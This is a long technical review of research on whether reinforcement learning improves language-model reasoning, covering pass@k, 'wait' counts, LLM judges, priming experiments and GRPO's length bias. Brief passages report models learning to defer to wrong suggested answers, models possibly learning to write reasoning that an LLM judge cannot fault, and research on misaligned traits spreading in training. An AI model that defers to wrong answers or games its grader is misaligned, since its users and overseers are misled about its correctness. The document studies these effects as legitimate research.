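The trained model is the same in every row, so choosing the last row over the first nearly quadruples the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues trained the model with Qwen's template, and for that template the gain of 24.9 points is real. But deleting the template would have gained 11.7 of those points, nearly half, without any training. The remaining 13.2 points are a better estimate of what the training added, though a rough one, because seven extra AIME problems account for more than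 a third of them.

In a related experiment, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.9% before training with the R1 template, 24.2% with Qwen's template and 33.1% with no template. After reinforcement learning on a suitable set of questions, all three versions reached about 40%. Liu and colleagues concluded that the templates had destroyed ability that the training then rebuilt.

Dropping the template does not work for every base model. Without one, the Qwen2.5 models always tried to answer the question, perhaps because their pretraining data included questions joined to their answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer without a template, and it did better with the R1 wording. A fair baseline therefore requires trying several templates on each base model and reporting the best result.

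Formatting can similarly inflate the gain. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a short training run mainly taught the model to put its answers in the required format. After another 2,000 steps, accuracy under lenient grading rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The researchers considered this a modest but real improvement in reasoning, in addition to the much larger effect of formatting.

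### Counting more than one attempt

Even with ideal wording, a single sampled answer may miss something that the model can do. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. At a success rate of 0.1%, pass@256 is about 23% and pass@1024 is about 64%.

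Nobody knows p exactly, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives results that are too low on average. The standard remedy is to sample n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. The estimate is then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k answers that contain no correct answer. For example, if 1 of 10 sampled answers is correct, half of the possible groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting 10% into the first formula would give 41%.

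Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to test whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot. They compared models' performance in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after training. For mathematics, they mostly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but as k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them.

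One of their experiments followed Qwen2.5-7B through 450 steps of GRPO. Omni-MATH is a set of difficult competition problems, and the figures for it come from problems held out of the training:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 (%) | Omni-MATH, pass@256 (%) | MATH-500, pass@1 (%) | MATH-500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
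| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had barely changed. On MATH-500, pass@256 was slightly higher than before. The clear drop in pass@256 on Omni-MATH came later, while pass@1 was improving slowly. These figures fit the view that the training made existing successes more frequent, and give less support to the idea that it necessarily narrows what a model can solve.

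On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues gave each base model the same prompt as its trained counterpart, without solved examples. If that prompt put the base models at a disadvantage, their performance at large k is even more impressive.

They also included a positive control. DeepSeek had trained another model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by distillation, which means training on reasoning written by a stronger model. The distilled model clearly beat the base model at every k they plotted. Pass@k can therefore detect an expansion of ability, much as Cook and Fowler's extra test showed that their pigeon could tell the two boxes apart.

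### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Guessing is a serious problem for this measure in mathematics. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers in that range at random would be credited with solving about 64% of the problems at k = 1,024.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind rare successes. Of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. The trained model's result was 23 out of 25. On AIME, after removing problems that seemed easy to guess, they found sound reasoning for five of the base model's six hardest successes, excluding one ambiguous case, and for four of the trained model's six. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

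One of the base model's answers, printed as correct, shows how hard this checking is. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. Partway through, the base model gets a negative number, writes that "there is an error in our calculations", and starts again. It eventually reaches the correct answer, 73, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later treats 437 plus 468 as 805 instead of 905. The answer is partly luck because the two errors cancel, although the method is sound and the reflection is genuine enough.

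Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed this objection systematically in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the final answer and the written reasoning (chain of thought) are correct. They used an LLM judge to check each chain of thought several times, and compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with zero RL (RL applied directly to a base model).

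On ordinary pass@k, they reproduced Yue's result: the base model caught up as k grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The trained model's lead was smaller on MATH-500 and another competition set. It showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems, whereas the training had used only math problems with whole-number answers.

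The judge is the weak point in this evidence. Wen and colleagues inspected some of its decisions and agreed with them, but they acknowledge that the trained model may have learned to write reasoning in which this judge finds no errors. The judge was itself trained on the output of a DeepSeek reasoning model, so it may be more likely to accept reasoning written in the trained model's style. Even by the judge's assessment, on training problems that the trained model had come to answer correctly nearly every time, typically only about 70% of the correct answers to a problem had fully correct reasoning.

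A reward for the final answer alone can improve a model's reasoning if the model already reasons correctly in some of its attempts. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability a, flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability b, and a share q of the attempts use correct reasoning. The average reward is qa + (1 − q)b. Attempts with correct reasoning therefore score (1 − q)(a − b) above the average, and flawed ones score q(a − b) below it. If a is 0.9, b is 0.1 and q is 0.2, the average reward is 0.26, so correct reasoning scores 0.64 above the average and flawed reasoning scores 0.16 below it.

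This argument partly answers Kambhampati's objection about rewarding dead ends. But it fails wherever a flawed habit leads to right answers as often as a sound one, and it doesn't show whether the good reasoning was new to the model.

### Whether training adds new solutions

Other researchers looked for problems that a model could solve only after reinforcement learning. The clearest case is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a family of synthetic problems designed to require unfamiliar strategies. The model solved none of them in 128 attempts each, then solved all of them after reinforcement learning in several stages. It had already been tuned to follow instructions before this training, and synthetic problems differ from competition mathematics. Still, the result is hard to explain as a small increase in something the model was already doing.

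Longer training may also matter. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes ProRL, an experiment that ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. ProRL widened the range of problems solved on some difficult programming tasks and some tasks unlike those in training, but plateaued on others. Wen and colleagues note that the ProRL researchers also acknowledged some losses in pass@k.

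In mathematics, the gains are smaller. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collected problems that base models had failed in 1,024 attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved only a modest share of them, while distilled models did better. The researchers suggest that the base models could learn the solutions but that reinforcement learning rarely finds them by exploration. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined easier problems. It identified 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards when it always chose its most probable token. With random sampling, the model already got them right 23.5% of the time before training, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

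Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 can also hide new abilities. In their experiments, the model wrote eight answers per problem during training. If even one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 1.4 in a quadrillion. More training on that problem cannot noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can concentrate the model on a few favored solutions and make it lose rare successes on other problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

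Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable. Some of this movement would occur by chance. A problem that a model solves on average once in a thousand attempts has about a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256, so sampling the base model again would make some problems appear newly solvable.

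Their intervention is better evidence. They updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, but their setup gave wrong answers a negative reward, so the model could still learn to avoid them. Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's, so the decline that Yue and colleagues measured seems to come at least partly from which problems the training concentrates on. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from a set of 3,000 problems. The problems at risk were those the base model solved only occasionally, and protecting them during training reduced the damage.

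The model's earlier training may also affect the outcome. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, though 32 attempts are too few to show that the base model lacked the solutions. Usually only pass@1 improves, and the researchers suspect this happens when a model has already seen worked solutions to the same questions.

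None of the 2026 work settles the dispute in general. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines a model's internals and argues that the training changes which outputs the model tends to produce but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. That supports Yue's side, but only for arithmetic. The survey suggests that many of the results conflict because the base models differed in how well they already suited the task, and this fits the evidence fairly well. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a solution more frequent if the base model already finds it occasionally. When the base model almost never finds a solution, ordinary training tends to stall, though staged or prolonged training has sometimes succeeded.

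Yue and colleagues have since stated their conclusion more cautiously. In the slides for their talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, they said that RLVR gains "rarely expand" what a model can solve and limited the claim to current open-source training. They also reported that a preliminary check on Magistral-medium, a stronger model trained purely with RLVR, agreed with their earlier results.

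### Getting more from the base model without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more frequent, sampling from the base model more cleverly should produce similar results. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* without any training, answer key or outside judge.

They began from the probability that the base model gives to a whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Raising this to the fourth power makes an answer that was twice as likely as another 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens each token choice separately, without regard to what follows. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and another leads to two answers with probabilities of 30% each. Lowering the temperature favors the second opening, because its total probability is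 60%, whereas sharpening whole answers favors the first, because it leads to the most probable single answer.

Computing these probabilities for every possible answer would be impossible, so Karan and Du approximated them by repeated rewriting:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares how probable the base model finds the old and new versions. It usually keeps the more probable one, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each.
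4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer is finished.

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature and 74.8% with the rewriting method. The version trained with GRPO scored 78.5%. Lowering the temperature alone therefore recovered about two-thirds of the apparent gain from training, and rewriting recovered about 87%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rewriting scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%, though the GRPO training used only mathematics.

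The method's largest win over GRPO was 59.8 points on HumanEval, with another model, Phi-3.5-mini. But GRPO had reduced that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so the gap is weak evidence of what good training adds.

Karan and Du estimate that the method also generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, whereas the trained model gets its higher score on MATH-500 in a single pass. The experiment still shows that the base model already tends to assign high probability to good answers, so it had much of the information needed to choose them before reinforcement learning.

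### What a rare success leaves out

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is of little use to someone who asks once. Suppose training raises the success rate from 0.1% to 90%. Both versions will almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 10,000 attempts, so their pass@k scores at k = 10,000 will be nearly the same. But in a single attempt, only the trained model is likely to be right. A user who sampled the base model 1,000 times would get about one right answer, with no obvious way to identify it without an answer key.

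The same applies to reflection. If a base model catches an error in one answer out of a thousand and the trained version catches errors in most answers that contain them, training has taught it something, even though the behavior existed beforehand.

Step-zero counts can't show whether training taught the model when to reconsider, because they record how often a model writes reflective phrases but not whether something was wrong when it wrote them. Pass@k doesn't measure reflection, since a model may reach the right answer without reconsidering a step. Giving the pencil test to the model before and after training would check this more directly.

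## Tracing and altering the model's learning history

Researchers rarely know a language model's learning history as fully as Epstein knew his pigeons', but a few developers now publish much of it. OLMo-3's developers released copies of the model from pretraining, mid-training (a late stage of pretraining on selected data, often including worked reasoning) and reinforcement learning. Anyone can run these copies in order and see when a behavior appears.

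Kou and colleagues did this for the word "wait". They gave 120 models from many developers problems from MATH-500 and counted how often the word occurred per 1,000 tokens. Dividing by length avoids the flaw in DeepSeek's raw counts. They treated a rate below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, or one "wait" in 20,000, as near absence.

### Where "wait" comes from

Eighteen of the models were trained with zero RL from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the 18 still hardly ever wrote the word. Some of that gain probably came from recovering from an unsuitable template, as with Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, but the word counts after training don't depend on how low the base model scored.

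A model could also use different wording when it re-checks its work. Kou and colleagues searched their own runs on Qwen2.5-Math models for a list of phrases that often open a revision. Nearly all the matches at the start of a sentence were "however", while "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" hardly appeared.

The count of 18 leaves out some runs. After several non-Qwen models scored far below their published accuracy, the researchers decided to exclude any released model that reached less than half of its published score, and any model with 20% or more of its answers cut off by the length limit. Choosing the rule after seeing those scores is grounds for some suspicion, but the rule hardly changes the result, since 22 of 23 runs fit the pattern without it.

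The exception is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, or about 126 times in the same amount of text. Most of these uses opened a self-correction, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The rate ranged from 0.14 to 0.37 under other sampling settings, so the increase was not a fluke of one sample.

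Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in this base model, because Qwen3's developers describe a pretraining stage with extra scientific, reasoning and synthetic data. That may be right, but one could explain any exception this way after the fact. Their own GRPO run from the same base briefly reached 0.08 per 1,000 tokens but ended at only 0.03, so the training recipe may matter as well. At the least, General-Reasoner shows that reinforcement learning can make an extremely rare word appear regularly.

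None of these runs used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, whereas R1-Zero has 671 billion, and larger models might behave differently. Kou and colleagues note that the report on Ring-Zero, a trillion-parameter model trained with zero RL, describes self-verification emerging but gives no figure for how often its base model produced "wait".

If reinforcement learning rarely introduces the word "wait", an earlier stage of training must. In OLMo-3, "wait" occurred at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during the main part of pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a hundredfold increase. The reasoning traces in the mid-training data are the obvious candidate for the source, but this comparison can't isolate their effect because mid-training included much else. The increase may also reflect the model's improved problem solving. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 0.1% to 35.7% over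 the same stage, and a model that isn't producing solutions has few occasions to reconsider one.

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces had a similar effect. Developers fine-tuned 14 models in this way from base models that did not use the word "wait", and 13 of the fine-tuned models wrote it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The other, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, wrote it 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens and more often opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps".

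Several of these models share a single base, Qwen2.5-32B, which removes one source of variation:

| Model built on Qwen2.5-32B | Training | MATH-500 (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero RL | 91.4 | Below 0.01 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Zero RL | 76.4 | Below 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 89.5 | 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning on undisclosed data, then reinforcement learning | 89.6 | 4.42 |

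(DAPO-Qwen-32B is not one of the 18, because its developers published no MATH-500 score to check against.)

Open-Reasoner-Zero and the distilled model have almost the same accuracy, but Kou and colleagues found "wait" only four times in Open-Reasoner-Zero's text. At the distilled model's rate, it would have appeared about 7,700 times. The models also differ in their training questions, answer lengths and much else, so the table can't isolate the effect of the traces.

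### What happens to a habit the model already has

R1-Zero's base model could already write "wait", so it is better compared with models whose base versions could too. In OLMo-3 RL-Zero, a version of OLMo-3 trained with zero RL, the frequency of "wait" rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900 and ended at 12.4. In MiMo-7B, it rose from 4.95 to 6.62.

Kou and colleagues then applied their own GRPO recipe to the same OLMo-3 base. After 400 steps, their model wrote "wait" at 0.81 times the base model's rate, while the released model had reached 1.58 times the base rate by that step. A second version of their recipe added a small KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point. Its result was ambiguous, at 0.97 times the base rate across all answers and 1.13 times across answers that finished within the length limit.

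All these recipes reward correct answers, so rewarding correctness was not enough to make "wait" more common, even in a model that already wrote it thousands of times. The researchers did not identify which difference between the recipes was responsible, and because they ran each recipe only once, chance may have contributed.

The increase in OLMo-3 RL-Zero was also largest on easy problems, where the word should appear less often if it tracked real doubt. The rate rose from 4.62 to 17.10 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, compared with 5.03 to 7.37 on AIME 2024.

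The form of "wait" changed too. The base model nearly always wrote "Wait," with a comma, but by the end of training only 37.5% of occurrences took that form, and doubled forms such as "Wait, wait" had become nearly twice as common. Sentences that began with the word shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1. On one problem that the model solved both before and after training, the number of occurrences rose from 10 to 36. The base model had written "Wait, is that correct?", while the trained model wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was already right.

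### Planting the word and training it away

Comparisons between released models don't establish whether the earlier data caused the later behavior. Kou and colleagues therefore planted the habit themselves by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which almost never wrote "wait", on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait,". They fine-tuned other copies of the model on the same solutions with "Next," in place of "Wait,", or with no opener. They predicted that GRPO would make the planted word more common, and then applied it.

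The opposite happened. The model wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens after fine-tuning, but not once in 3,066,514 tokens after 400 steps of reinforcement learning, by which point accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. In the copy seeded with the neutral word "Next,", the training removed all but 12% of the planted openers.

An obvious alternative explanation was that "wait" might have disappeared along with other filler as the answers got shorter. The researchers had capped answers at 3,072 tokens, and 48.4% of the fine-tuned model's answers hit the cap and received no reward. This favored short answers, and average length fell from 2,466 tokens to 767.

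One check used a version seeded with only 64 solutions, whose answers hit the cap 18.5% of the time. It also lost the word "wait". A stronger check repeated the experiment with a cap of 8,192 tokens. Among answers that finished, "wait" fell from 7.45 per 1,000 tokens to less than 0.01, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. The share of answers hitting the cap fell only from 23.3% to 18.6%. Since "wait" almost vanished while overlong answers remained nearly as common, length probably doesn't explain the word's disappearance.

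The same long-cap experiment with "Next," ended at 66.6% accuracy, with no "wait" in more than 8 million tokens, so the gain didn't depend on having started with that word.

However, the planted "wait" was a poor substitute for the natural kind. The solutions were short and correct, and the word only opened sentences, so the model had little chance to learn it as the start of a useful correction. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can remove a reflective mannerism while accuracy rises, but a model that had learned to catch mistakes might well have kept saying "wait".

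### Whether "wait" follows a mistake

The pencil test checked whether a model reconsiders "48 divided by 6 is 7" more often than it reconsiders the correct version. Kou and colleagues ran essentially this test on the checkpoints of OLMo-3 RL-Zero. For each problem, they prepared a partial solution with correct steps and a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

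This gives a hit rate, which is how often "wait" follows an error, and a false-alarm rate, which is how often it appears when there was no error. The hit rate alone would be misleading, because a model that wrote "wait" after every step would score 100%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two rates into two measures. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the response separates errors from correct steps. The criterion, c, is how much it takes to produce the response at all:

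d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The position is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above. A d′ of zero means "wait" is equally likely with and without an error. The model writes "wait" rarely when c is high and often when c is negative.

| | OLMo-3 base | After zero RL |
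|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| z(hit rate) | −0.073 | 0.634 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.845 | −0.662 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| Criterion c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

(Kou and colleagues report the last d′ as 1.29, after a small statistical correction to the rates.)

Training made the model more likely to write "wait" in general, and also better at writing it in the right place. This contradicted the researchers' prediction that the word would gradually lose its connection with errors. It is also the best evidence in their study that reinforcement learning taught a model something about when to reconsider. A model that had only learned to write the word more often would have shown a lower c and an unchanged d′.

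The improvement did not appear in every model. When the researchers counted any reflective phrase, d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09 in OLMo-3 RL-Zero. In two OLMo models that had been fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, it rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in one and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the other.

Even with better sensitivity, most "waits" are false alarms when errors are rare. If one step in twenty contained an error, then by the rates in the table, about 11% of the base model's "waits" and about 13% of the trained model's would follow a real error.

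The test also uses planted arithmetic errors, and Essential AI's researchers found that models recover from these more readily than from their own mistakes. A model can also write "wait" after an error without fixing it.

### A judge that reversed the trend

To study the behavior itself, someone has to decide which sentences revise earlier work. Researchers usually give this job to an LLM judge, because people are slow and expensive. Kou and colleagues checked two such judges against a panel of ten annotators with PhD-level training, who agreed on labels for 60 sentences without being told which checkpoint each came from. The figures are weighted to represent all the sentences that each checkpoint wrote:

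| Who labelled the sentences | Base: share that revise | Late in zero RL: share that revise |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Revisions became much more common during training according to the human labels, but halved according to the first judge's labels. A researcher who had used only that judge would have wrongly reported a decrease.

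The judge's agreement with the panel, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.64, not far below the other judge's 0.71. But its errors were concentrated in the base model's sentences, where it marked revisions that the panel did not. When a judge's error rate changes from checkpoint to checkpoint, that change can be mistaken for a change in the model.

The human figures are also rough, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The 95% interval for the 15.9% figure runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. The panel settled each label by discussion, so there is no measure of how often its members disagreed.

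The same panel read some of the "waits" that OLMo-3 wrote before reinforcement learning. Only 2 of 27 from pretraining and 15 of 27 from mid-training were reflective. Counting the word therefore overstates reflection, even in the model where its origin is clearest. It can also miss reflection when a model goes back and changes a number without writing "wait".

Unreliable judging spoiled another of the experiments. Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," after correct steps to see whether the word alone would push the model into revising them. According to the first judge, the base model revised 11.7% of correct steps after "Wait," and 5.0% after "Next," while the trained model revised 20.8% and 5.5%. That would suggest that training had strengthened the effect of the word itself. But when the panel labelled 40 of these continuations, the judge had caught only about a quarter of the revisions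 that the panel found. An automatic detector of changed values found no effect, but a second language model confirmed only 5 of 50 changes that the detector had flagged. The researchers called the experiment inconclusive.

### Teaching a model to backtrack first

A more direct way to study learning history is to give copies of one model different skills and then train them all identically. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, using the number puzzle Countdown. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a player could answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Countdown suits this experiment because players need little mathematical knowledge but usually have to try several combinations.

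Two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

The difference seemed to come from what the models did before training. Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviors: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), subgoal setting (breaking the problem into steps) and backward chaining (working back from the target). Qwen's base model showed all four far more often than Llama's. GPT-4o-mini is another LLM judge, with the weaknesses just described, but the main results don't depend on it because a program checks the Countdown answers.

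Two models from different companies differ in countless ways, so the researchers next changed Llama itself. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write attempts at Countdown problems using specified behaviors, and fine-tuned copies of Llama on 1,000 attempts of each kind, a step they call priming. Then every copy went through the same reinforcement learning:

| What Llama learned before reinforcement learning | Result on Countdown afterwards |
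|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Examples with empty reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Examples with meaningless filler, as long as the full reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Examples with all four behaviors | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| Examples with all four behaviors, every solution wrong | The same as with the ordinary examples |

The filler condition tests whether Llama only needed to write more. If so, filler should have helped, but it did not. Empty reasoning harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviors it had started with.

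The most interesting condition used wrong solutions, which contained checks and changes of approach but never a right answer. Llama could not have learned how to solve those problems from them. It learned that in later training, which rewarded whichever attempts succeeded. The contrast with the ordinary examples is slightly weaker than it sounds, because Claude had made mistakes in those too.

The experiment resembles teaching some pigeons to push and others to climb before giving them all the same test, but its result shows less about novelty. Epstein's pigeons had to combine separate skills in a new situation, whereas the primed models had already been trained on backtracking in Countdown. Llama learned to use backtracking well, but it didn't have to apply it to a new kind of problem.

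The priming experiment also lacks a control set of Countdown attempts without backtracking. Every set of examples with real reasoning included backtracking, and neither control set contained any mathematics. So Llama might have benefited from 1,000 Countdown attempts written by a stronger model, whatever behaviors they showed.

A second experiment partly fills this gap. Gandhi and colleagues sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained the four behaviors, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups in the same format of questions, thoughts and answers. They trained one copy of Llama on 8.3 million tokens from the pages with the behaviors and another copy on the same amount from the pages without them. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the first copy performed about as well as Qwen and the second improved little. The two datasets aren't perfectly matched, because the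 researchers told the rewriting model to make sure the behaviors appeared in the first, and it may have added some that weren't in the original pages. Still, web pages are different enough from Countdown that familiarity with the game can't explain the result.

Gandhi and colleagues concluded that these behaviors help cause later improvement, and the evidence for this is good for small models on Countdown. They also describe the behaviors as necessary, but one game is not enough evidence for that, because different problems may call for different behaviors.

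This is compatible with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which improved enormously without the word "wait", because Gandhi's team counted what the models did, whether or not they used a particular word. Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until something worked. A count of reflective words would have shown a decline, although the model was still searching.

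### Why training spreads some habits and removes others

Reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking in the primed Llama and removed the planted "wait" from Qwen2.5-Math. Researchers had installed both habits by fine-tuning, and neither reward explicitly scored them. The outcomes probably differed because backtracking helps in Countdown, whereas adding "Wait," to the start of a correct sentence does not help. Reinforcement learning also affected habits differently within the same model. When Llama was primed with all four habits together, training strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining.

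Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this kind of selection with an equation that George Price devised for evolutionary biology. Give every possible answer a trait score s, such as 1 if it contains "wait" and 0 if it does not. Let ω be the factor by which one training step changes that answer's probability. For a trait that one can read directly from the text, the change in its average level T is:

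ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability and negative if they tend to lose it. Suppose 10% of answers contain "wait", and a training step multiplies their probabilities by 1.09 and the probabilities of all other answers by 0.99. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.09 − 0.1 = 0.009, so the share of answers with "wait" rises from 10% to 10.9%.

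If no sampled answer has the trait, s is always 0, so the covariance is 0 and the trait cannot spread. This formalizes the point that training can only reinforce what the model happens to write. But a language model gives almost every word some small probability, so a word that seems absent is usually just rare. A rare word can spread if a few samples contain it and score well, which may explain the General-Reasoner result.

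Under the equation, a trait can spread without helping. In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which each question came with another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Agreeing with the suggestion had often accompanied a right answer in training, so it spread, even though it later led to wrong answers. The researchers call such a trait a hitchhiker.

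Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the same question. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It focuses mainly on misaligned traits, so it applies to reflection only by extension.

Price's equation is true by definition, no matter what the training rewards. It describes how an existing trait becomes more or less common, but not where the trait came from, and the covariance can be positive whether the trait produced the successes or merely accompanied them. Kou and colleagues did not measure the covariance for "wait". The word may have spread in OLMo-3 because re-checking led to right answers, or because the word tended to appear in answers that were succeeding for some other reason.

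## Whether the training objective itself lengthens answers

DeepSeek described the growth in R1-Zero's answers as the model learning to spend more time thinking. Liu and colleagues suspected that some of it came from GRPO, the training algorithm, which penalizes a long wrong answer less per token than a short one. A model could therefore learn to write longer wrong answers whether or not the extra text helps.

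### The GRPO formula

For each question, the model writes G answers, and a program gives answer i a reward Rᵢ. GRPO then adjusts the model to increase this quantity, averaged over questions:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ rᵢₜAᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ]

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

From the inside out, the parts are:

- rᵢₜ is the updated model's probability for token t of answer i, divided by the probability that token had when the model wrote the answer. It starts at 1.
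- Aᵢ is the answer's advantage. Every token in an answer has the same one.
- "Min" and "clip" stop the update from pushing a token further once its ratio has moved by more than ε in the direction the advantage favors.
- 1/|oᵢ| turns the sum over an answer's tokens into an average, where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens.
- 1/G averages over the answers in the group.

(Some versions also subtract a KL penalty, which doesn't affect the argument about length.)

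At the start of an update, every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The log-probability gradient of each token in answer i is therefore weighted by Aᵢ/|oᵢ|, apart from the constant 1/G.

To see whether the two divisions belong there, one can work out what the update should be if the aim is simply to raise the average reward. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the derivation. Since an answer's probability is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The direction that raises the average reward fastest is then:

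∇J = average of [ R × Σₜ ∇log p(oₜ) ]

Here ∇log p(oₜ) is the change in the model's parameters that makes token t more likely. Each token has the weight R. Subtracting a baseline from R makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average, because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, and pushing every answer up equally achieves nothing. With the group's mean reward as the baseline, each token has the weight Rᵢ − mean(R). (The mean includes the answer's own reward, but this only shrinks all the weights by the same factor.)

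Neither the answer's length nor the standard deviation appears in this result, so dividing by either one shifts the update away from the direction that raises the average reward. Liu and colleagues call both divisions biases for this reason.

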